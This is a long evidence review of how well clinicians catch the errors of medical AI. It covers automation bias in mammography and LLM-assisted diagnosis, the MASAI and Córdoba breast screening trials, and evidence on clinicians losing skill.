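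If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, it makes 100 errors and gets 900 cases right. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and overturns 3% of the correct outputs misses 20 errors and adds 27, so the final error rate is 4.7%. A reviewer who catches 20% and overturns 10% misses 80 and adds 90, so the final error rate is 17%, which is worse than the 10% without review.

Review therefore reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*o*, which means the AI's error rate has to be above *o*/(*o* + *c*). That threshold is 3.6% for the first reviewer and 33% for the second.

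| AI's error rate | After a reviewer who catches 80% and overturns 3% | After a reviewer who catches 20% and overturns 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.3% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 17.0% |
| 30% | 8.1% | 31.0% |

The same reviewer helps much more when the AI performs poorly. At a hospital where a model transfers poorly and errs in 30% of cases, the careful reviewer removes nearly three quarters of the errors. When the AI errs in only 2% of cases, that reviewer introduces more errors than they remove. By this calculation, the case for checking every output is strongest when a system is new to a hospital and weakens as the system improves.

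The formula is a simplification, because *c* and *o* will not stay fixed as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be subtle and missed by clinicians too, and clinicians who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, so *c* could fall. These clinicians would probably also overturn fewer correct outputs. The formula also counts all errors equally. A reviewer who catches 10 missed cancers but orders 20 unnecessary repeat scans has increased the number of errors, but has probably done more good than harm.

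### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, takes the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. They saw a suggested category for each scan and believed it came from an AI system, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

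| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate if 30% of suggestions are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the review formula. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have had an error rate of 30%. The very experienced radiologists did barely better than that, and the others did worse.

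Some of these errors reflect ordinary disagreement rather than automation bias. Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, and even the very experienced group's answers differed from the AI's suggestion about 18% of the time when it was correct. Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared these results with the radiologists' performance without AI. Still, ordinary disagreement is unlikely to explain gaps of 37 to 60 percentage points.

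A smaller experiment at the University of Nottingham did include that comparison, using mistakes made by a commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the results, which appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten professional mammogram readers went through the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with the software. The cases included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% when using the software.

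The radiologists could find 71% of these cancers unaided, but the share of the software's misses that they caught, *c*, was much lower because seeing the software's output changed how they read the scans. A clinician's unaided skill is therefore a poor guide to how well he or she will check a machine.

The software also marked 14 normal mammograms as suspicious. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the software, compared with 21% when they read alone. The software displayed every region that scored at least 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the marks scored between 10 and 35, the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two. A reviewer may therefore catch an AI's false alarms quite well and still overlook most of its misses.

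Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on cancers the software had missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with the software and 0.47 without it. A difference this small can hardly explain a 32-percentage-point loss of sensitivity by itself, although Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writes of AI "closing our eyes". The readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The study was also small, and everyone read without the software first, so the order of the sessions may have affected the results.

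AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's answer first, they followed the wrong recommendation in 36% of the altered cases. This rate was 42% for the least experienced radiologists and 30% for the most experienced. When they saw the AI's answer after their own reading, they changed a correct first impression to match it in 34% of the altered cases.

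*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* suggests that experience can completely protect readers against an AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans. Of the scans that the AI had wrongly marked, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, and the Nottingham readers also coped fairly well with false alarms. Neither result gives much reassurance that readers will catch disease the AI misses.

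### Wrong diagnoses from an LLM

A radiologist can check a mark on a scan by looking at that part of the image. A written diagnosis is harder to check because, as Sánchez points out, the doctor has to do much the same reasoning as someone starting from scratch. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted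 errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning.

The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the group given flawed recommendations.

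These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation lowered physicians' scores, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, physicians lost about 28 points on each of those. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among those who did.

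However, the trial compared bad advice only with good advice. Part of the 14-point difference is therefore help that the group given bad advice never received, and separating that from the harm would have taken a third group working without ChatGPT. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least some of the harm is real.

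The trial shows that 20 hours of training is not enough to make a doctor a reliable check on an LLM. It can't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it.

### Whether the problem is AI or bad advice

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have replied that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so results like these don't show that doctors are especially easily misled by machines. A mistaken referral letter might have done as much damage. Rodman also co-wrote the October commentary arguing that doctors must keep making the decisions.

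Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

The reply is a good objection to the word "automation" in "automation bias", but a much weaker defence of case-by-case review. A hospital needs to know how often the reviewer stops an error, and that rate is the same whether the reviewer trusts machines too much or trusts advice too much. The reply also leaves out a difference in scale. A colleague who misreads a rash affects the patients who see that colleague, while a popular LLM may make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

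If the source of advice makes no difference to whether doctors catch its mistakes, a label reminding them that a machine wrote it probably won't help much. Doctors need an independent way to tell whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

### Whether explanations help

Explaining how the AI reached its answer might help clinicians catch its mistakes. American regulators rely on this idea when they exempt decision-support software whose reasoning a professional can check independently.

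Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. Participants saw only the answer and a confidence level, a heatmap of the areas that influenced the answer, a set of similar photographs, or a paragraph of reasons from an LLM. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

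The 623 laypeople judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. When the AI was right, the LLM's explanations raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the answer alone. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered their accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6 for the answer alone. The explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

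The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Wrong AI answers, with or without an explanation, made almost no difference to their accuracy. Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall", and medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task.

That conclusion is too generous to the physicians. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time, so a wrong suggestion could rarely turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They also made poor use of the AI when it was right. Its answer was correct for about 79% of the photographs, but the physicians' first choice was correct for only about 33% even after they had seen it. They must therefore have put something else first in more than half of the cases where the AI was right. In at least about a quarter of those cases,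 the correct diagnosis was not among their three choices. Doctors who ignore many of the software's suggestions are well protected from its mistakes, but they lose much of its benefit. These physicians had only a photograph to go on, though, with no history and no chance to examine the patient.

In Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), the physicians gained 25.8 points from the AI's answer alone and 17.7 from the answer with an LLM's reasons, though chance could explain the difference. Without AI, the physicians' confidence had almost no relation to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08), but with the LLM's reasons the correlation rose to 0.49. Doctors who can tell which of their answers are doubtful can ask a dermatologist about those cases.

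Radiologists in another experiment did benefit from written reasoning, though perhaps not for the reason the researchers suggest. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw GPT-4's output as a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step group was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group without AI.

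Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. Their figures support this only when that format is compared with a list of five possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed GPT-4's first choice in 63–80% of cases where it was wrong, perhaps because a list of five feels complete. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice 30% of the time, about the same as those who saw only a brief answer (25–31%). The step-by-step group differed from the others because GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% compared with 75%), and the radiologists were somewhat more willing to follow its correct advice. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage.

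Their results also show that radiologists can reject a wrong answer without correcting it. The step-by-step group rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses and 6–9% of its right ones. If they had replaced every wrong diagnosis they rejected with the right one, their accuracy would have been about 87%. But GPT-4 alone, at 80%, was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so many of the rejected errors must have been replaced with other wrong diagnoses. The formula does not count those errors as caught.

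The best result for explanations comes from Pesapane's mammography experiment. When radiologists also saw a heatmap, the share of wrong recommendations they followed fell by about half, from 36% to 18% when they saw the AI's recommendation first. But the heatmaps came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. They may have remembered some of them, although the gap of at least a month between sessions makes this less likely. Pesapane tells trainees that a heatmap shows which parts of the image the software used but not why, and that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing. The evidence therefore doesn't support relying on explanations to make review safe. Whether they help seems to depend on who reads them, what form they take and how easily the reader can check them against the image.

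### Warning the doctor about a particular answer

Unlike an explanation, a warning doesn't come from the system whose answer is in doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial they posted in June. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases.

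Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. The second was the average of three accuracy ratings of ChatGPT's recommendation for the current case, each from an LLM of a different family, shown as a number and as a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

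This is encouraging, since the groups differed only in something a hospital could cheaply add to its software. But the true effect may be very small, and the design can't separate the effects of the two cues. The three LLMs that did the rating may also have had an unusually easy task, because a researcher planted the errors and ChatGPT might never have made them. When ChatGPT gets a case wrong by itself, other LLMs trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give the answer a green light. A doctor who had learned to trust the light would then be less likely to check the answer than a doctor with no light. A trial with ChatGPT's natural errors would show how often this happens.

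### How far the experiments predict practice

In nearly all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in 30% of the main set in the Dratsch study, half of the flawed group's cases in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, and nearly half of Nottingham's set. Researchers use high error rates because at a realistic rate of, say, 3%, each doctor would have to review hundreds of cases to produce enough mistakes to study.

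The artificial setting of these experiments probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. No patient will suffer, so participants may take less care. They also can't examine the patient, order another test, ask a colleague or see whether the treatment works, which is how doctors catch some wrong diagnoses in practice.

In other ways, the experiments make reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they would be in practice. People who keep finding mistakes have much more reason to stay alert than a radiologist whose software has been right for the last 200 films. Participants also know that researchers are studying them. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had more than 12 minutes for each case, which is longer than many real appointments.

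Planted errors raise a separate difficulty, because real AI errors tend to fall on cases that doctors also find hard. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this overlap without planting errors in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could see live suggestions from an AI assistant in about half of them. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, while those who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time.

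Seeing the suggestion accounted for at most 17 points of the 55.8%, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Without the second group, a researcher might have attributed the whole 55.8% to automation bias. The assistant improved the doctors' accuracy overall, and its maker is among the authors' affiliations. The 38.8% is also a problem for review, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone can't catch it, however sceptical he or she is of machines.

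There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, tested whether doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes alone which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot. The evidence is weaker than that, because if the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions as the doctors, the notes would look alike even if the doctors had copied its reasoning. The test also didn't single out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, which are the ones that matter here.

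So a hospital shouldn't use the 45.5% from Dratsch and colleagues, or any other figure from these experiments, as its own value of *c* in the formula. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. In studies of scans and of written cases, wrong advice made clinicians more likely to answer wrongly, and the effect was usually weaker, but rarely absent, in the most experienced.

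### Which ways of reviewing have evidence behind them

The most common recommendation is for clinicians to form their own view before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues and Pesapane both recommend this, and Pesapane calls it the cheapest protection available. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports a related idea, in which users must commit to a diagnosis before the AI suggests others to consider.

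The evidence for this is weaker than the agreement suggests. In the skin experiment, seeing the AI first made people more deferential. Among physicians who saw an LLM's reasons, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But by the end of the task, the order had made no difference to accuracy. In Pesapane's experiment, the order barely changed how often radiologists followed wrong recommendations (36% compared with 34%). Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them early but made little difference when they saw them late. These findings are consistent with each other if doctors who have already made up their minds resist good advice as well as bad. Reading first would then raise both *c* and *o*, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is wrong.

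A better argument for reading first is that it lets a hospital measure its reviewers. If a radiologist records an opinion before opening the AI's output, the hospital can count how often the output changed that opinion and, once it knows which patients were ill, how often the change was for the better. That would give it *c* and *o* for its own staff and software. Pesapane suggests a simpler version, a one-line note each time the clinician overrules the software or defers to it. Both methods take extra time.

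Because readers in the Nottingham study dismissed false alarms more easily than they noticed misses, the researchers advise manufacturers to set thresholds that leave as few cancers unmarked as possible. They also warn against adding more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over mammograms with at least four marks and 25 seconds over those with none. These recommendations conflict, since a lower threshold usually produces more marks. The advice to minimise misses may also not apply outside image reading, since too many false sepsis alerts can lead nurses to ignore the true ones.

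Case-specific warnings are the best-supported remedy for clinicians missing errors in LLM advice. The support comes from one randomised trial with planted errors. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposed a similar measure in 2023, showing users the probability of each output. He also proposed teaching users how the system reasons and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

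Accountability matters most to the argument for keeping a clinician in charge of every case, because Parsons and Rodman expect doctors to think harder when they must answer for the outcome. None of these experiments tested that. Researchers could easily test it by repeating either of the Pakistani trials and telling a randomly chosen half of the physicians that they would have to defend each diagnosis to a senior colleague the next morning.

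## Whether patients do better when clinicians and AI work together

Clinicians who follow some of an AI's mistakes may still do better with it than without it, because it can also catch theirs. Experiments with planted errors can't show whether they do, since the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. A fair comparison has to use the errors the AI naturally makes and test three arrangements: the clinician alone, the clinician with AI, and the AI alone. Few studies include all three. Breast screening research comes closest, and it also has a good measure of harm, because many of the cancers that screening misses are diagnosed within a couple of years.

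### The MASAI trial

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a trial in southwest Sweden, tested whether AI software could identify which scans needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical.

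In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the software Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that roughly a tenth of scans fell at each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then looked at the places the software had marked. They were instructed to call back women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

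*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. The table's interval cancer counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

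| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The average number of human readings per woman fell from about 2.1 to 1.2.

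Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, which ecancer presents as a reduction. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

The sensitivity figures also need some care. Cancers found at screening and interval cancers total 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other group. Two random groups of almost the same size should develop about the same number, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. The software probably helped radiologists find some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years, or never. Earlier detection may save lives, but finding a cancer that would never have surfaced is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment the woman did not need.

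If all 65 were overdiagnosed, AI-supported reading would have found 273 of the remaining 355 cancers, or 77%, and its advantage in sensitivity would shrink by about half. That assumption is extreme, because 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers that are still confined to the milk ducts. Later screening rounds should help to show how much overdiagnosis there was, because the other group should catch up in the number of cancers found if the software only brought diagnoses forward. Sánchez notes that no MASAI analysis has measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

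MASAI partly supports the view that a clinician must decide every case. A radiologist read every scan and made every decision, and Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing professionals with AI. But the trial also removed the second radiologist from about nine scans in ten, based on the software's output, and screening got no worse, so more human checking is not always safer.

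The trial can't show whether the gain came from the marks, the scores or the instruction to call back the riskiest 1% by default. It also took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A hospital with different machines or less experienced readers would need its own figures, as supporters of system-level oversight would expect. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, also wants continuous monitoring wherever programmes introduce AI.

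### Scans that no radiologist reads

A Spanish trial gave the same version of Transpara more autonomy. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, put the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software alone cleared every scan it scored 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Every scan went through both strategies, so no woman depended on the software's all-clear.

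The AI strategy found 228 cancers with 64% fewer readings than standard reading, which found 198. But it would have recalled 5.5% of women instead of 4.8%, or about 220 more women, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set for recalls.

The detailed counts in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* help to separate the effect of the software acting alone from the effect of its help. The software cleared 19,917 scans, and standard reading found cancer in 11 of them, about one in 1,800. Clearing scans could only lose cancers, so the gain must have come from radiologists reading the riskier scans with AI. They were not perfect either. Standard reading found another 13 cancers among scans that the radiologists in the AI strategy had read and not recalled. The AI strategy therefore missed 24 cancers that standard reading found, and standard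 reading missed 54 that the AI strategy found. (ScreenPoint Medical's own account compares 11 with 54, which leaves out the 13.)

A programme could keep the gain and avoid the 11 losses by having radiologists read everything with AI. Having two radiologists read the 19,917 cleared scans would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer found. At half a minute per reading, that is 30 hours per cancer. MASAI's rule would have given these scans one reader, halving the reading time. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), ten of the 11 cancers (91%) were each spotted by only one of the two standard readers. A single reader might therefore have caught about six, provided the low AI score did not make them less careful.

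This is the best evidence so far for letting tested software act alone on a narrow task. The radiologists in Córdoba independently checked every case, whereas Utah's reviewers relied on information that the software had gathered. Whether 30 hours of reading is too much for one cancer depends on what else the radiologists would do with the time. If many women were waiting for biopsies, the radiologists would probably do more good by spending those hours on biopsies.

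Two things count against moving straight to practice. The trial could not measure interval cancers because the women had the benefit of both strategies, and the 11 cancers do not include any that both strategies missed. Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans, a three-dimensional form of mammography that made up fewer than half of the total, so a sensible limit on use might exclude these scans. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

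An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared two radiologists, one radiologist with AI, and AI alone on the same women. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, two radiologists found 250 cancers, and one radiologist with AI found 261. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 0.98 times as many as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), or about 245. AI alone was therefore roughly as good at finding cancer as two radiologists, and adding one radiologist to it found perhaps 16 more cancers among some 58,000 women. That is again about 3,600 readings per extra cancer, although the uncertainty around the 16 is large.

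### Results from other screening programmes

In MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD, AI partly replaced a second radiologist. Korea's national programme uses only one radiologist, so a study there could test what AI adds to a single reader. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, with no significant change in recalls.

Routine use seems to give a benefit close in size to that in MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a study of 463,094 women in Germany, where cancer detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about the same. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced AI, and the false-positive rate fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups may explain part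 of the gain.

Software that does well in a test can still run into problems in daily use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first human reader on 115,973 stored NHS mammograms. The software had a sensitivity of 54% and the reader 44%. Both figures are low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted later cancers. The software's specificity was slightly lower than the reader's, at 94.3% compared with 95.2%. When the researchers ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new scans differed so much from the old ones that they had to recalibrate its threshold.

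Researchers in Aberdeen used AI as an extra check after radiologists had finished reading the scans. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women and that the AI check led to the detection of 11 more. This arrangement does not depend on the software's all-clears being right, but it saves no reading time. An old coding error in the IT system also kept the scans of 4,992 other women from reaching the software, and the software's exclusion rules removed another 1,260 examinations. The coding error affected 29% of the women, which supports the case for system-level oversight, because such a fault is hard to spot by looking at one patient at a time.

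### Large language models

Sánchez summarises a 2024 LLM trial by Goh and colleagues, in which fifty American physicians worked through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. Experts who didn't know which group had written each answer marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them.

The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. After adjustment, this was 16 percentage points higher than the score of physicians without it.

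The physicians would have done far better if they had copied GPT-4's answers. Goh and colleagues suggested that some wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations. Sánchez offers another possible explanation, that a written diagnosis is hard to check.

This result counts against the view that a clinician must decide every case, because physicians' control over the final answer reduced accuracy on these cases. Parsons and Rodman can reply that they already concede diagnosis from written cases to AI, and that someone else had gathered and selected the facts in these cases. The trial gives only limited support for letting an LLM act alone, because real patients leave out information. It shows most clearly that hospitals can't infer from a model's accuracy how well their doctors will do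 with it.

Sánchez calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but Cusacovich and colleagues cite later ones. In one, GPT-4 brought a modest improvement. Others suggest that the benefit depends on training doctors or on designing how they work with the model.

In their own trial with simulated patients, the doctors named up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the AI assistant and 74.6% with it. The doctors' first choice was right in 47.8% without it and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

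The comparison probably overstates how much the assistant helps. Doctors in the unassisted group could not look anything up, while those in Goh's trial could use their normal sources, so part of the gain may come from having any reference at all. The assistant and the simulated patients also both ran on GPT-4o, so the patients may have described symptoms much as the assistant would, making them easier for it to diagnose than real patients.

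*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with 2,069 real patients who were about to see one of 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of them first talked to a chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Half of these patients had a member of staff to help them use the chatbot.

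Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who hadn't used it. Patients who had used it also rated communication with the doctor higher, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.4. They had already spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so they spent more time in total, while the doctor spent less. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. They rated the reports much more useful than those for the other patients, which contained only age and sex, so almost any summary would have been rated higher.

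Staff help made no difference to these results, which the researchers take as confirmation that the chatbot can operate autonomously. This holds only for the interview, because staff were there to help patients use the chatbot, not to check its medical advice, and a specialist then saw every patient. The trial therefore supports having AI prepare cases for a clinician to decide, but it didn't test whether the clinician could be absent. Its main results also don't cover whether patients got the right treatment or recovered sooner.

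All of these trials used models of the GPT-4 generation, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Doctors could gain more by following a better model, but it is less certain that they would, because GPT-4 already performed much better than the physicians in Goh's trial and barely helped them.

### How few studies measure patients' health

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey of research on clinicians and AI working together. It includes 140 studies from January 2015 to October 2025 that met its criteria, of which 121 (86%) reported positive results.

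The 86% figure is weak evidence that collaboration between clinicians and AI works. A study could count as positive because its users liked the software, and 54 of the 140 studies did not compare people working with AI to people working without it. Studies with good results are also more likely to be published. Strong and colleagues themselves warn against reading the figure as an estimate of how well the collaboration works.

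Most of the studies measured only the decision, such as whether the diagnosis was right or how long it took. Even among the 26 studies of treatment, where one would most expect to find patients' outcomes, only four measured them. The four covered asthma, sepsis alerts, scans of the heart's arteries and surgical planning. The review reports that relatively few of all 140 studies linked the collaboration to outcomes for patients or health systems, but it gives no total.

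A better decision doesn't always help the patient. If software detects more strokes but the hospital has no free operating team, patients wait just as long. Sánchez describes a trial at four American stroke centres in which automatic alerts got 243 patients to clot removal about 11 minutes sooner. That should help, since brain tissue dies quickly without blood, but the trial was too small to show whether the patients recovered better.

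Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also tested the AI alone. The other 31 can show whether clinicians did better with AI, but not whether the two together did better than the AI alone. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies which found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the full benefit of combining the two is uncommon.

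This gap in the evidence affects all three views. Supporters of case-by-case review often say that a doctor with AI does better than either alone, but breast screening is one of the few fields with much evidence for this. Supporters of autonomous AI need the missing AI-only results even more. A hospital that wants to oversee its software by tracking results has few published studies to help it decide which to collect.

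### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

Trials that run for a few months can also miss harm that develops slowly. Doctors who come to rely on the software may get worse at working without it, and so be less able to help when it fails. Strong and colleagues found that the studies in their review seldom raised this possibility and did not systematically test it over time.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the extra growths in the first trial were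 small, and neither trial followed patients to see who developed cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had used such software performed without it. Using records from four Polish centres, they compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors carried out all 1,443 procedures. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

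Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are others. The doctors were not assigned to use AI at random, and there was no comparison group that continued without it. Detection might have fallen anyway because of the season or some other change at the centres. Doctors may also have preferred to use AI on patients at higher risk, in which case those left for ordinary colonoscopy would have had fewer adenomas to find. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

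Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. Doctors who have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen might look less carefully when there is none, and could perhaps recover the habit of looking carefully within days. A missed growth is just as bad for the patient either way, but the remedy would be different.

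Taken at face value, the figures give a rough estimate of how often doctors need to use the software for it to do more good than harm. If it raises detection by 9 points when it is on and lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, detection rises overall when doctors use it in more than 40% of procedures, since 6 ÷ (6 + 9) = 0.4. A hospital that uses it in almost every procedure would gain, although detection would drop if the software broke down. A hospital that shares one system between five rooms might lose, because it could use the software in only about 20% of procedures.

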